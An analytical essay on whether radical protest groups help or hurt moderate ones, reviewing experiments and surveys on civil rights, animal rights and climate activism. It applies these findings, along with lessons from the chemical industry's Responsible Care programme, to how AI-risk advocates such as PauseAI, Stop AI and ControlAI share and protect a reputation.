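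According to *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, Morgan's (1990) review of Haines's book, moderate civil rights groups' outside income generally rose from 1957, and the movement's total income grew dramatically in the 1960s. After 1965, income fell for SNCC and the Congress of Racial Equality, the two most radical groups. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped increase the moderates' income. He also argued that when officials had to choose, they chose the moderates' demands. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 during a racial crisis, and both gave older organisations things they had wanted for years.

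Some donors preferred moderates. The Rockefeller Archive Center found that the Ford Foundation's largest civil rights grants in the late 1960s went to the National Urban League and the NAACP, and that a Ford officer described the approach as favouring "rational" action. But Ford might have preferred established organisations that worked on education and law even if nobody had rioted.

Haines had to estimate 46% of the income figures or leave them blank, mostly because some organisations wouldn't share their financial records. His records were better for the moderates than for the radicals, so the rise in the moderates' income is the more reliable half of the finding. The cause of that rise is less certain. It began almost a decade before "Black Power" became a slogan, so militancy of that kind can't explain all of it. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since a group losing supporters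 to a moderate rival may turn to radical tactics to win back attention.

### Experiments that separate tactics from demands

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, avoided these problems by inventing the groups. In their first experiment, 1,116 Americans read about one animal rights group and then about a second, moderate one, whose description was always the same. The researchers varied the first group's demand (better conditions on farms, or an end to all use of animal products) separately from its tactics. In some versions, the group held peaceful marches. In others, it blocked traffic and doused meat lorries in blood, and some of its members advocated violence.

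The second experiment, with 1,656 people, was about climate change. Depending on the version, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members either marched or damaged oil companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars.

Participants' average support for the second, moderate group was as follows.

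| What the first group demanded | First group was peaceful | First group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights, moderate demand (scale of 1–7) | 4.90 | 5.32 |
| Animal rights, radical demand | 5.12 | 5.17 |
| Climate, moderate demand (100-point scale) | 68.4 | 73.5 |
| Climate, radical demand | 70.2 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics by the first group raised support for the moderates by 0.24 points in the animal rights experiment and 3.8 points in the climate one. Each effect is about a seventh of a standard deviation. If we picked at random one person who had read about radical tactics and one who had read about peaceful ones, the first would support the moderates more strongly about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the tactics made no difference.

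The moderates' gain was much smaller than the radicals' loss. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics lowered support for the first group by 0.95 points, four times what the moderates gained. A radical demand lowered support for the first group even more, by 1.93 points, but had no reliable effect on support for the moderates. When the first group stayed peaceful, the moderates had slightly more support in both experiments if that group's demand was radical, but differences that small could easily be chance.

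The table also shows that radical tactics helped the moderates less when the first group's demand was radical too. In the animal rights experiment, the gain shrank from 0.42 points to 0.05. The researchers couldn't rule out chance here either, but the difference is a reason not to assume that being more extreme in every way makes a group more useful to moderates.

Simpson and colleagues explain the gain as a contrast effect. After reading about a radical group throwing stones and bottles, people rated the moderate group's tactics as less radical, although the description of those tactics hadn't changed. They then identified more with the moderate group. The effect was similar for Republicans, Democrats and independents. Support for climate policies and for broader animal rights issues didn't fall.

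Participants who had read about radical tactics expected other people to be more supportive of the moderate group, and this expectation accounted for much of their own greater support. After the researchers controlled for it, the remaining effect of the radical tactics on support for the moderates was negative, a sign of guilt by association. Contrast and this spillover can therefore operate at the same time, and in these experiments contrast was stronger.

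The contrast between the two groups may not outweigh spillover everywhere. Participants read about the groups within minutes of each other and answered questions that checked their understanding of each, which made the two easy to compare. Simpson and colleagues expect more spillover when people hear about the groups weeks apart, or when opponents persuade the public that the groups are really the same.

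Other researchers have found the effect in some experiments but not others. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues had people read fictional newspaper articles. In the first experiment (485 participants), about a protest over sustainable catering at a British university, a radical flank raised support for the moderates. In the second (455 participants), about a campaign against fracking in the United States, its only effect was to lower support for the radicals.

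In the largest test, none of the extreme actions studied increased support for a more moderate climate group. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports the experiment, which used a representative sample of 8,001 French adults and was preregistered, meaning that the researchers committed to their analysis in advance. Participants read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, or were in a control group.

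This result is hard to dismiss because the sample was so large. If the researchers divided participants evenly, each of the five groups had about 1,600 people, enough for a 98% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the American experiments. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the French researchers compared extreme protest with a control condition, while the Americans compared it with peaceful protest. But the French result should worry anyone who wants to rely on the contrast effect.

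### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

In November 2022, the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, ran nationally representative surveys before and after the campaign, with 1,415 respondents. They also asked about Friends of the Earth, an older and more moderate organisation. Within two weeks, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with stronger identification with Friends of the Earth and more support for it.

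This is better evidence than Haines had, because the researchers had surveyed people before the protest. It is weaker than an experiment, because nobody randomly assigned people to notice Just Stop Oil. Someone who started reading more climate news that fortnight might have become both more aware of Just Stop Oil and fonder of Friends of the Earth as a result. The effect also seems to have been slight. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) write in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* that surveys around real events support the radical flank effect only "to a very small extent".

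Their own study followed British press coverage of Just Stop Oil for three years, until the group announced an end to its disruptive protests in March 2025. They also ran a small, unrepresentative survey of 250 people in July 2023. It found that 83% had heard of the group, but only 17 people could say roughly what it wanted, which was an end to new oil and gas licences. *The Guardian*, a fairly sympathetic newspaper, clearly stated this demand in 19 of the 27 articles that mentioned the group in April 2022, but in only two of 34 in June 2023.

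That may help explain why demands mattered less than tactics in the American experiments. Simpson's participants had just read what each group wanted, and still paid more attention to what it did. Outside an experiment, most people may never learn what an extreme group demands, and a demand they haven't heard can't make a milder one look reasonable by comparison.

The coverage was also very hostile. The word "eco-zealots" appeared in 1,353 articles that mentioned Just Stop Oil between March 2023 and March 2025. A government minister, Grant Shapps, called the Labour Party "the political wing of Just Stop Oil" because Labour also opposed new licences. He was trying to persuade voters that a large, moderate organisation and a small, radical one were the same thing, which is what Simpson and colleagues had warned about.

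Just Stop Oil helped draw attention to oil and gas licensing. Articles mentioning oil or gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, shortly after a surge in coverage of the group. That summer, public opinion moved against a ban on new licences, mainly among people who had voted Conservative. Berglund and colleagues attribute this to the government's arguments about energy security, since hardly anyone knew that Just Stop Oil was asking for a ban. By February 2025, more people supported a ban than opposed it, as they had in May 2023. Concern about climate change stayed high throughout.

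Naming Just Stop Oil may have made survey respondents harsher towards protesters. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues asked what punishment would suit non-violent but disruptive protest, such as blocking a road, and only 29% chose prison. A year later, a majority in a different survey approved of the long sentences that judges had given to Just Stop Oil activists. The questions also differed in other ways, so the name can't account for the whole difference.

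### What happens to the cause

Extreme protest reliably makes people dislike the protesters. Researchers disagree about whether it also reduces support for what the protesters want.

*The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on movements that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. People who read about actions that were highly disruptive or harmful to others identified less with the movement and supported it less. They also became less supportive of its central cause, largely regardless of their politics or their previous views on the issue. Such actions can still put effective pressure on institutions, so an activist may have to choose between pressure and popularity. Two of the three researchers also found in 2022 that extreme voices can benefit moderate ones, so the two results don't come from rival groups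 of researchers.

In France, extreme protest also reduced people's willingness to join the climate movement and their support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. Both fell further as the actions became more extreme.

Most of the other recent studies found that protests reduced support for the protesters but not for their goals. In *Just Stop Oil*, Davis (2022) described experiments in which he had lowered people's support for protesters without changing their support for the protesters' demands. In *Worth the Risk?*, Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) found that people disapproved of mass obstruction by climate activists, but their support for the activists' goals didn't change significantly. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies by Nylund and colleagues, one of 178 Australian psychology students and one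 of 511 people in Britain. The studies found that extreme tactics can alienate people from the activists, but no evidence that they harm the wider movement or climate action.

*How Confrontational Protest Shapes Public Opinion* reports two surveys and two experiments in Germany. Blockades and attacks on artworks reduced sympathy mainly among people on the left, because people on the right had little sympathy to lose. Views on policy didn't change. Dasch and colleagues similarly found that people who sympathised with a cause reacted more strongly to its tactics. A radical group's behaviour therefore seems to have the most effect on the people moderates most need.

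| Study | Radical group | Moderate group | Cause or policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, two experiments | Fell | Rose slightly | No change |
| Dasch and colleagues, first experiment | – | Rose | – |
| Dasch and colleagues, second experiment | Fell | – | – |
| Ostarek and colleagues, surveys | – | Rose | – |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | Fell | No rise | Fell |
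| Feinberg and colleagues, six experiments | Fell | – | Fell |
| Joly and colleagues | Tactics disliked | – | No change |
| *How Confrontational Protest Shapes Public Opinion* | Fell | – | No change |
| Nylund's studies, in Anthropocene Magazine | Fell | – | No change |

None of these studies found that radical tactics made people like a moderate group less, whereas the scandals in milk, cars and science usually hurt bystanders. A likely reason is that Volkswagen's cheating gave buyers grounds to wonder whether BMW cheated too, while anyone can see that a group with a petition is not joining another group in throwing stones.

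A moderate group could in principle gain supporters while its cause loses them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 people in a town of 100 support climate policy: 20 back a radical group, 30 back a moderate one and 10 back neither. After the radical group stages a blockade, half of its supporters leave. Six of them join the moderate group, which grows to 36, and four stop supporting climate policy, which leaves it with 56 supporters in the town.

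The moderates now have 36 supporters instead of 30, so their treasurer may well conclude that the blockade helped, even though the cause has fallen from 60 supporters to 56. Haines measured donations to moderate groups, which could rise whether the whole movement grew or shrank, but he also found that the movement's total income grew. No study in the table found both a gain for moderates and a loss for the cause, so the example shows what could happen, not what usually does.

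### Whether audiences see two groups or one

The moderates' gain should depend on the audience seeing them as separate from the radicals, though the evidence for this is mostly indirect. Chenoweth and Schock (2017) cite research on the Texas women's movement by McCammon, Bergner and Arch, who found that moderates benefited from conflict with radicals because it let them distance themselves publicly, which gave them a chance to appeal to political elites.

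Most people don't see extreme and moderate groups side by side. Testori and colleagues (2026) point out that someone following the news may see a single report of one protest, with no moderate group for comparison. If a reader sees only a report of activists gluing themselves to a road, and first hears of a moderate group a month later, she may simply remember that climate activists block roads.

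This problem is worse when the radical act is violent and the person who commits it belongs to no group. Simpson's stone-throwers belonged to a named organisation, which made it easy to tell them apart from the moderates. The man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home had no organisation, so opponents could choose the label themselves and used "doomers".

Chenoweth and Schock examined 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of them with aims as large as overthrowing a government. They found that an armed group fighting for the same goal had no general tendency to help or hurt a campaign, although it helped some and hurt others. Even where armed groups helped, an arson attack is unlikely to do the same for people trying to arrange meetings with senators.

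### Extreme claims instead of extreme tactics

Some AI campaigners resemble the groups in the experiments fairly closely. Stop AI combines radical tactics with a radical demand. In the experiments, that combination helped moderates less than radical tactics alone. PauseAI has a radical demand but protests lawfully. Simpson and colleagues found no reliable benefit from a radical demand, so their results give little support to the argument that a group like PauseAI makes moderates look reasonable by contrast. PauseAI might still help by getting AI onto the political agenda, which the experiments didn't test.

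Eliezer Yudkowsky doesn't fit any of the groups in the experiments. He writes books, and people are shocked mainly by his claim about extinction. Simpson and colleagues suspect that demands matter less than tactics because "actions speak louder than words". If so, an extreme claim should have as little effect on moderates as an extreme demand. But few people could remember what Just Stop Oil wanted, and "everyone dies" is much easier to remember than a policy on licences.

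An extreme claim, unlike an extreme tactic, can also be a reason to doubt moderate claims. Blocking a road is no evidence about whether the climate is warming. But if an official finds the reasoning behind one forecaster's 95% risk of extinction absurd, she has some reason to doubt another forecaster who uses similar reasoning to reach 10%. Their shared reasoning makes the forecasters more like the Chinese dairies with shared suppliers than like the stone-throwers.

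After hearing 95%, the official may find the person who says 10% more sensible by comparison, but she may also find 10% less alarming than she would have on its own. Alternatively, the 95% could make her more worried, because people's estimates often drift towards a number they have just heard, even one they reject.

In an example with invented numbers, officials start out thinking the risk is 2%, and anyone who finds a speaker credible moves halfway to the speaker's estimate. A moderate who says 10% then moves each official who finds them credible by 4 points. If half of the officials do, the average estimate rises by 2 points. If an extreme speaker raises that share to 60% by making the moderate seem reasonable in comparison, the average rises by 2.4 points. If the extreme speaker lowers it to 40% because distrust spills over to the moderate, the average rises by 1.6 points.

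The extreme speaker may also persuade some officials directly. If one in twenty finds the speaker's 95% estimate credible and moves halfway to it, the average estimate rises by another 2.3 points, far more than the 0.4 points the moderate gained or lost. An advocate who cares only about how worried officials are might therefore accept some damage to moderates' credibility. One who needs officials to trust a particular proposal might not, because the average rises even though nineteen in twenty officials are unconvinced.

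### Experiments on warnings about AI

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, which tested whether extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read none.

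Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which would suggest distraction, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for their large number of comparisons. In the third experiment, with 4,800 participants, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been chance.

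In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines distract people from bias or job losses. It doesn't rebut critics such as Natasha Lennard, who are more concerned about executives and legislators.

Researchers from the Seismic Foundation and two other organisations surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They tested which of 18 messages, three on each of six themes, would do most to make people act. In each of fifteen rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked fourth of the six themes even among 18- to 24-year-olds, the age group that liked those messages most.

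The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They think underestimating exponential growth makes scenarios like "AI 2027" feel unrealistic. Their survey measured which messages worked, so it can't show which of these explanations is right.

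This method also ranks the themes, so one has to come last even if every message makes people more willing to act. The low rank of extinction, as in the Social Change Lab's British trial, therefore doesn't show that talking about it puts anyone off. The researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI policy, and had practical reasons to want to identify the most effective message.

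A much smaller study surveyed people who heard the bluntest version of the warning in person. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and then answered objections from the physicist Greg Kestin. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers of 89 people surveyed both before and after. The median estimate of the chance that AI would kill or permanently disempower humanity, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

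Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. With only ten experts, that could be chance, but it fits Buck Shlegeris's view that informed listeners are harder to impress.

Soares, the speaker, was also one of the study's two authors, there was no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title. Before the talk, 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 180 people attended, and 40 answered only the first survey, so nobody knows whether the talk put some of them off. The study shows that a blunt speaker can persuade people who are willing to listen, but not how a hostile or indifferent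 audience would react or whether a speaker who put the risk at 10% would have done better.

None of these AI studies asked participants how much they trusted the person giving the warning or other people who give similar warnings. Hoes and Gilardi compared extinction with other subjects, as did the Seismic researchers, but neither team compared a confident claim about extinction with a cautious one. The experiment sketched earlier, in which people read about one advocate and then rate their trust in another, could make that comparison if the first advocate put the risk at 95% for some participants and at 10% for others. If the 95% claim raised trust in the second advocate, contrast would apply to claims as well as tactics. If it lowered that trust, the fishery comparison would hold for overclaiming even where it fails for blockades.

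Simpson's climate experiment did not test what happens when a forecast fails. The radical group in it wanted to end fossil fuel use within a year, but participants never had to look back and see that this had not happened. Someone who says that AI will kill everyone by 2030 might make a colleague who says "perhaps within decades" sound prudent. If 2030 passes without that happening, the colleague will still benefit from the comparison only if people remember that the two made different forecasts.

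## Whether advocates can protect a shared reputation

Some fishing communities have kept their shared fish stocks healthy for generations without a single owner or government intervention. If a reputation is also a commons, people who warn about AI might be able to protect theirs in a similar way. Chemical companies tried to protect their shared reputation after the worst industrial accident on record, and a few AI groups have expelled members or publicly broken with former allies.

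### Ostrom's conditions

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share an open resource are trapped into overusing it, as Elinor Ostrom recounts in *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions*. Ostrom, a political scientist, compared communities that shared fisheries, forests and groundwater, and found that many had organised themselves to prevent overuse. The lasting arrangements had several features in common: clear boundaries, rules that the users could change, monitoring, penalties that started small, and quick ways to settle disputes. According to the Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles*, these features are usually missing where a commons has failed.

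Nobody can count the people who warn about AI the way a fishing village can count its boats. Anyone can join them by speaking, and journalists and opponents decide who gets the label.

Protecting the reputation with rules is no easier. In Ostrom's lasting cases, most of the people affected by a rule could help to change it, and what each user took from the resource depended partly on the labour or money they put in. AI advocates have no assembly to pass rules, and they disagree about what the rules should say, since some want more talk of extinction and others want less. Someone who spends a month checking a forecast gets no larger share of the group's credibility than someone who posts a frightening guess.

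Advocates do better on monitoring, because anyone can check a public warning, whereas a fishing boat can land its catch unseen at night. But the people who check most closely are often opponents. In *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, the monitors are the users themselves or people at least partly accountable to them. A critic who collects embarrassing quotations isn't accountable to the advocates and has little reason to record the forecasts that came true.

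Penalties and disputes are harder to manage. An advocate who thinks a colleague has exaggerated can complain privately or denounce them in public, with few options in between. A funder can cut a grant, but that doesn't worry campaigners who never took its money. Advocates also have many of their arguments on public forums, where critics can quote either side.

A single organisation such as PauseAI can meet most of these conditions because it has members, rules and a way to remove people, but the wider group of people who warn about AI meets hardly any of them.

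### What chemical firms did after Bhopal

The American chemical industry had a similar problem, since its trade association could expel a company but not remove it from the industry. In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites polls in which favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another.

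In October 1989 the association launched Responsible Care, a set of codes that every member had to adopt. Jennifer Nash, who studied such codes, notes that trade associations have imposed them only in industries that people see as untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking self-control.

Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, tested whether the programme protected firms from each other's accidents. They searched news reports from 1980 to 2000 and ended up with 92 accidents that had injured or killed someone. (They left out Bhopal itself because it was so extreme.) They then looked at what happened to the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations. Share prices move for many reasons, so they isolated the effect of each accident in three steps:

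1. They used roughly 250 trading days before the accident to estimate how each firm's shares normally moved with the market.
2. From this they predicted the firm's return on each day around the accident.
3. They subtracted the predicted returns from the actual ones and added up the differences through the fifth day.

Suppose a firm's shares normally rise 1.2% when the market rises 1%. If the market rises 1% in the days after a rival's accident and the firm's shares rise only 0.1%, the accident seems to have cost the firm 1.1% of its value.

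The firms that had the accidents lost 1% on average over the whole period. The average accident also caused losses for other firms with a plant in the same branch of the industry.

| Period | Loss to other firms |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began | Negligible |

In the years after Bhopal, an accident cost uninvolved chemical firms about as much as accidents typically cost the firms responsible. These accidents were far smaller than Bhopal, which suggests that one disaster can change how much blame spreads after later minor incidents. If people who warn about AI risk are like chemical firms, the worst effect of an attack by a self-declared believer in AI doom might be that the public blames all of them more when one later says something foolish.

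Barnett and King also asked who benefited from Responsible Care. Before the programme, an accident at a member of the trade association cost other firms about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident at a non-member. Afterwards that difference disappeared. But when another firm had an accident, members were no better protected than non-members. In effect, the programme limited the damage that a member's accident did to other firms, and non-members got this benefit without paying for it.

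That should have tempted firms to leave, and Barnett and King can't fully explain why they didn't. One suggestion is that chemical companies buy from each other, so large ones could pressure their suppliers. King and Lenox found that large and well-known firms were more likely to join, which makes sense if those firms had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. The most eminent AI advocates may have the least to lose from a shared bad name, which would give them less reason to join a similar effort.

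The share-price evidence has weaknesses. Only about 4% of the observations come from before Bhopal, so the 0.3% figure depends on a handful of accidents. The study also had no comparison industry, and other things changed in the same years. From 1987, for example, companies had to report their toxic emissions to the government, which gave investors another way to tell firms apart. But non-members had to report too, so this doesn't easily explain why the improvement came from accidents at member firms. Barnett and King also checked whether investors were forgetting Bhopal over time, and found no sign of it.

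### Looking responsible without being responsible

King and Lenox checked whether the programme's members had started behaving better, which would be the obvious explanation for its success. They used government records of toxic emissions, weighting 246 chemicals by how poisonous they are and comparing each plant with others of similar size that made similar products.

King and Lenox found that dirtier firms were *more* likely to join. Members then improved no faster than non-members, and in some analyses they improved more slowly, although that last result disappeared after controlling for lasting differences between firms.

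The codes made this easy. They required firms to set goals for reducing waste but set no minimum reduction, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Firms graded their own progress, no outsider had to verify it, and the association hadn't expelled anyone for falling short. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox warned that such a programme can become a smoke screen, because firms that all display the same commitment are harder to tell apart.

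Together, the two studies suggest that Responsible Care made accidents less damaging to the industry without making its members any cleaner. Plants could still have become safer while polluting as much as before. Barnett and King think openness may have made the difference, though they didn't measure it. Member firms gave thousands of plant tours, told their neighbours about the risks and supplied information quickly after accidents. People who already expect occasional accidents learn less from the next one. One city manager who toured an Exxon plant said he had lost his earlier fears, but added that it would be "ludicrous" to expect industry to be safe all the time.

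AI advocates could admit in advance that some of their predictions will probably be wrong. If a forecaster tells a legislator to expect several of her ten predictions to fail, the legislator will find it easier to accept a failure and keep listening to other forecasters.

A code of conduct that every group signs and nobody enforces would be dishonest, though it might work for a while. It would protect careless members only as long as outsiders couldn't check what they do, and anyone can check a forecast that gives a date.

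The chemical industry eventually had to tighten its programme. By 2002, the industry was telling critics that it had replaced the old codes and added a security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says the more effective programmes tend to have outside pressure from campaigners or regulators, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum for changing the rules.

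### Standards, retaliation and seals of approval

Winfree and McCluskey, who modelled the shared reputation of apple growers, proposed a minimum quality standard. Advocates couldn't agree on a standard for conclusions, because that would require a shared estimate of the risk. They might agree on a standard for procedure, such as promising to attach dates and probabilities to forecasts, to correct errors where the original claim appeared, and to say when they are repeating somebody else's estimate. People could keep these promises just as easily whether they put the risk of extinction at 10% or 95%.

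People can follow a procedural standard and still be badly wrong, which is also a weakness of the chemical codes. The standard would mainly improve traceability by helping an audience find out who had been wrong.

Their other remedy was retaliation. In its simplest form, every member takes care until one cheats, and then the rest stop taking care too. In the earlier example of five firms, cheating is profitable only if the others take more than about seven periods to respond. The limit is the same for twenty firms, but a single cheat is harder to notice because it lowers average quality by 0.04 instead of 0.13.

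Retaliation makes little sense for people who warn about AI. Careful advocates would have to punish an exaggerator by exaggerating too, which would hurt the cause they are trying to protect. An exaggerator who sincerely believes that everybody should be blunter would also welcome the punishment.

Charities have tried a gentler approach, which researchers call an "accountability club". Members promise to meet a standard, such as publishing audited accounts, in return for a seal they can show to donors. According to Barnett and King, this kind of signal is informative only if joining is worthwhile for careful organisations but not for careless ones, somebody credible does the checking, and the audience can reward members individually. Responsible Care had no outside checks and attracted the dirtier firms, so its badge was poor evidence of good conduct.

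Forecasters could probably meet these conditions better than campaigners. They could publish dated probabilities and let an outsider score them, and a bad public score would hurt a careless forecaster. But many of the claims that matter most, including predictions of extinction, would never produce a useful score.

A seal may also fail to reassure people, as government inspections of Chinese dairies did. A club gives its members another reputation to share, as Charity Navigator seems to have done for charities by displaying them together. One disgraced member of a forecasting club could therefore hurt the others more than if they had never joined.

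### Expelling members and disowning them

PauseAI has enforced its rules more visibly than most AI groups. Two of its early activists wanted to break the law in protests, and its leaders refused. "I kicked them out," Holly Elmore told Goldman. The two men founded Stop AI in 2024. Elmore also said PauseAI vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messaging so people don't associate it with extreme views.

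A ban on illegal protest is much easier to enforce than a ban on exaggeration would be. People can see whether somebody is blocking a door, and a court can settle any dispute about whether that was legal, but no court will rule on whether it is an exaggeration to claim a 95% chance of extinction.

The rule became valuable to PauseAI in November 2025. According to Transformer, Stop AI said one of its senior members had renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who stopped him from trying to buy weapons. Stop AI said it had warned the authorities and the AI companies. The man was one of the founders Elmore had removed, so PauseAI could truthfully say it had already parted with him over tactics.

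But the public still connected the two groups after he was expelled. Five months later, Altman's home was attacked, and police arrested a different man. Goldman's article after the attack introduced PauseAI and Stop AI together as groups "with similar names". The critic Nirit Weiss-Blatt told her that the views and actions of both could lead to radicalisation.

An expelled fisherman has to stop fishing, but an expelled advocate can keep talking, and may do so with fewer restraints. The two men had to follow PauseAI's rules to remain members, and once outside it they wrote their own. Nobody knows whether they would have calmed down if they had stayed, but a group that expels its most radical people loses whatever influence it had over them. John Sherman also kept speaking about extinction after the Center for AI Safety parted ways with him, and by November 2025 he had launched an organisation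 to do it full time.

Public disavowal is easier than expulsion and can be used for people who were never members, but it can draw attention to the connection it denies. After the alleged threats, PauseAI US said that it "does not work with StopAI" and hadn't since Stop AI's founding. Transformer pointed out that PauseAI had co-organised a protest the previous year with the person accused of making the threats. Both statements could be true, since Stop AI began that same year, but a reader who learns of the protest after reading the denial may trust PauseAI less than one who read neither.

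As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people read a disavowal. It convinces half of those who suspected a link that there is none, and it makes one in ten of the others start to suspect one. If 100 readers were suspicious beforehand, 140 are suspicious afterwards. If 500 were, the number falls to 300. At these rates, the disavowal reduces suspicion only if more than about 17% of readers already suspected a link. Groups should have a clear answer ready for reporters who ask, and be cautious about sending a press release to people who haven't asked.

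### Separate names, shared funders

Advocates can try to make themselves easier to tell apart instead of controlling each other. This is why Anton Leicht prefers narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency. If Stop AI blocks a road, a British MP who has met ControlAI's staff has good reason not to blame ControlAI.

Advocacy groups with separate names can still be linked through their funders. The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest single funder, also funds the publisher of Transformer, whose guide explains how PauseAI, Stop AI and ControlAI differ. Transformer discloses this, and also that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in AI safety. The guide may be fair, but a suspicious reader who wants an independent account of how the groups differ will notice that its publisher shares a funder with PauseAI.

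A shared funder can make blame spread further. Suppose the official in the earlier model learns that all the advocates have the same donor, and so raises her estimate of the chance that they are all alike from 10% to 30%. A scandal that would have lowered her trust in a bystander from 50% to 45% now lowers it to 35%.

Funders could improve grantees' conduct by setting rules, checking whether grantees follow them, and gradually reducing grants when they don't. This would meet Ostrom's conditions of monitoring and graduated penalties. But a funder that supervises what its grantees say becomes partly responsible for all of it, so outsiders would then be right to treat the grantees as one group.

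### Asking colleagues before speaking

Bostrom and colleagues, who described the unilateralist's curse, proposed a remedy they call the principle of conformity. Under it, each person should lean towards what the group as a whole would choose. They can do this by talking it over, allowing for the likelihood that their own estimate is too favourable, or deferring to a procedure such as a vote.

If the five advocates in the earlier example voted on the harmful statement and made it only when at least three approved, the chance that it comes out would fall from 58% to 3% when they judge independently, and from 41% to 11% when half of the variance in their errors comes from a shared source.

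Voting can also silence people who are right. If a statement would be as helpful as the previous one was harmful, the same vote blocks it 3% of the time when the advocates judge independently and 11% of the time when they share half of their error. A lone dissenter therefore most deserves a hearing in a group whose members all read the same writers. For example, a vote among experts might well have stopped ControlAI's parliamentary campaign, because many of them thought its subject was too extreme.

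Asking a few colleagues for their opinion, without being bound by the answer, avoids some of this danger. It needs no organisation and takes an afternoon. It works best if the colleagues come from different parts of the field and give their opinions before hearing each other's. Stop AI is unlikely to consult the people it heckles, though, so consultation would mostly restrain advocates who were already fairly careful.

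Consultation also helps critics who say that the warnings are scripted. If twenty groups agree on what to say about a new model, the critics are partly right, even if the groups have good reasons. Groups are less open to this criticism if they check each other's figures instead of agreeing on a shared message, and they could publish the results of those checks.

### The statement against Anthropic

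On 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning about AI systems that improve themselves while racing to build them first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the Center for AI Safety organised the statement. More specifically, the Center accused Anthropic of dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

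The statement can be read as an attempt to separate independent campaigners from a company whose warnings make the campaigners' own sound like marketing. Many campaigners signed it, including Elmore, Max Tegmark, Nate Soares of MIRI and ControlAI's Andrea Miotti. In 2023 the same Center had collected signatures from both Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei for its statement on extinction risk. Their signatures made the concern look respectable but also tied campaigners to the companies.

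The list of signatories makes this interpretation harder to defend. Steven Pinker signed, although he rejects the idea of AI doom, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, thinks the wording was vague enough for almost anyone to accept. The statement's phrase "self-serving regulation" fits both Verdon's worry that Anthropic will use regulation to force safety requirements on its competitors and the Center's complaint that Anthropic has fought safety requirements.

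A signature therefore reveals very little about what the signer believes. A reader of the statement could conclude that serious advocates are independent of the companies. They could also conclude that even the advocates think talk of AI safety is a sales technique, as critics of every extinction warning have been saying. The signatories also associated themselves with each other while distancing themselves from Anthropic. Sherman is on the same list as Dan Hendrycks, who heads the organisation that parted ways with Sherman.

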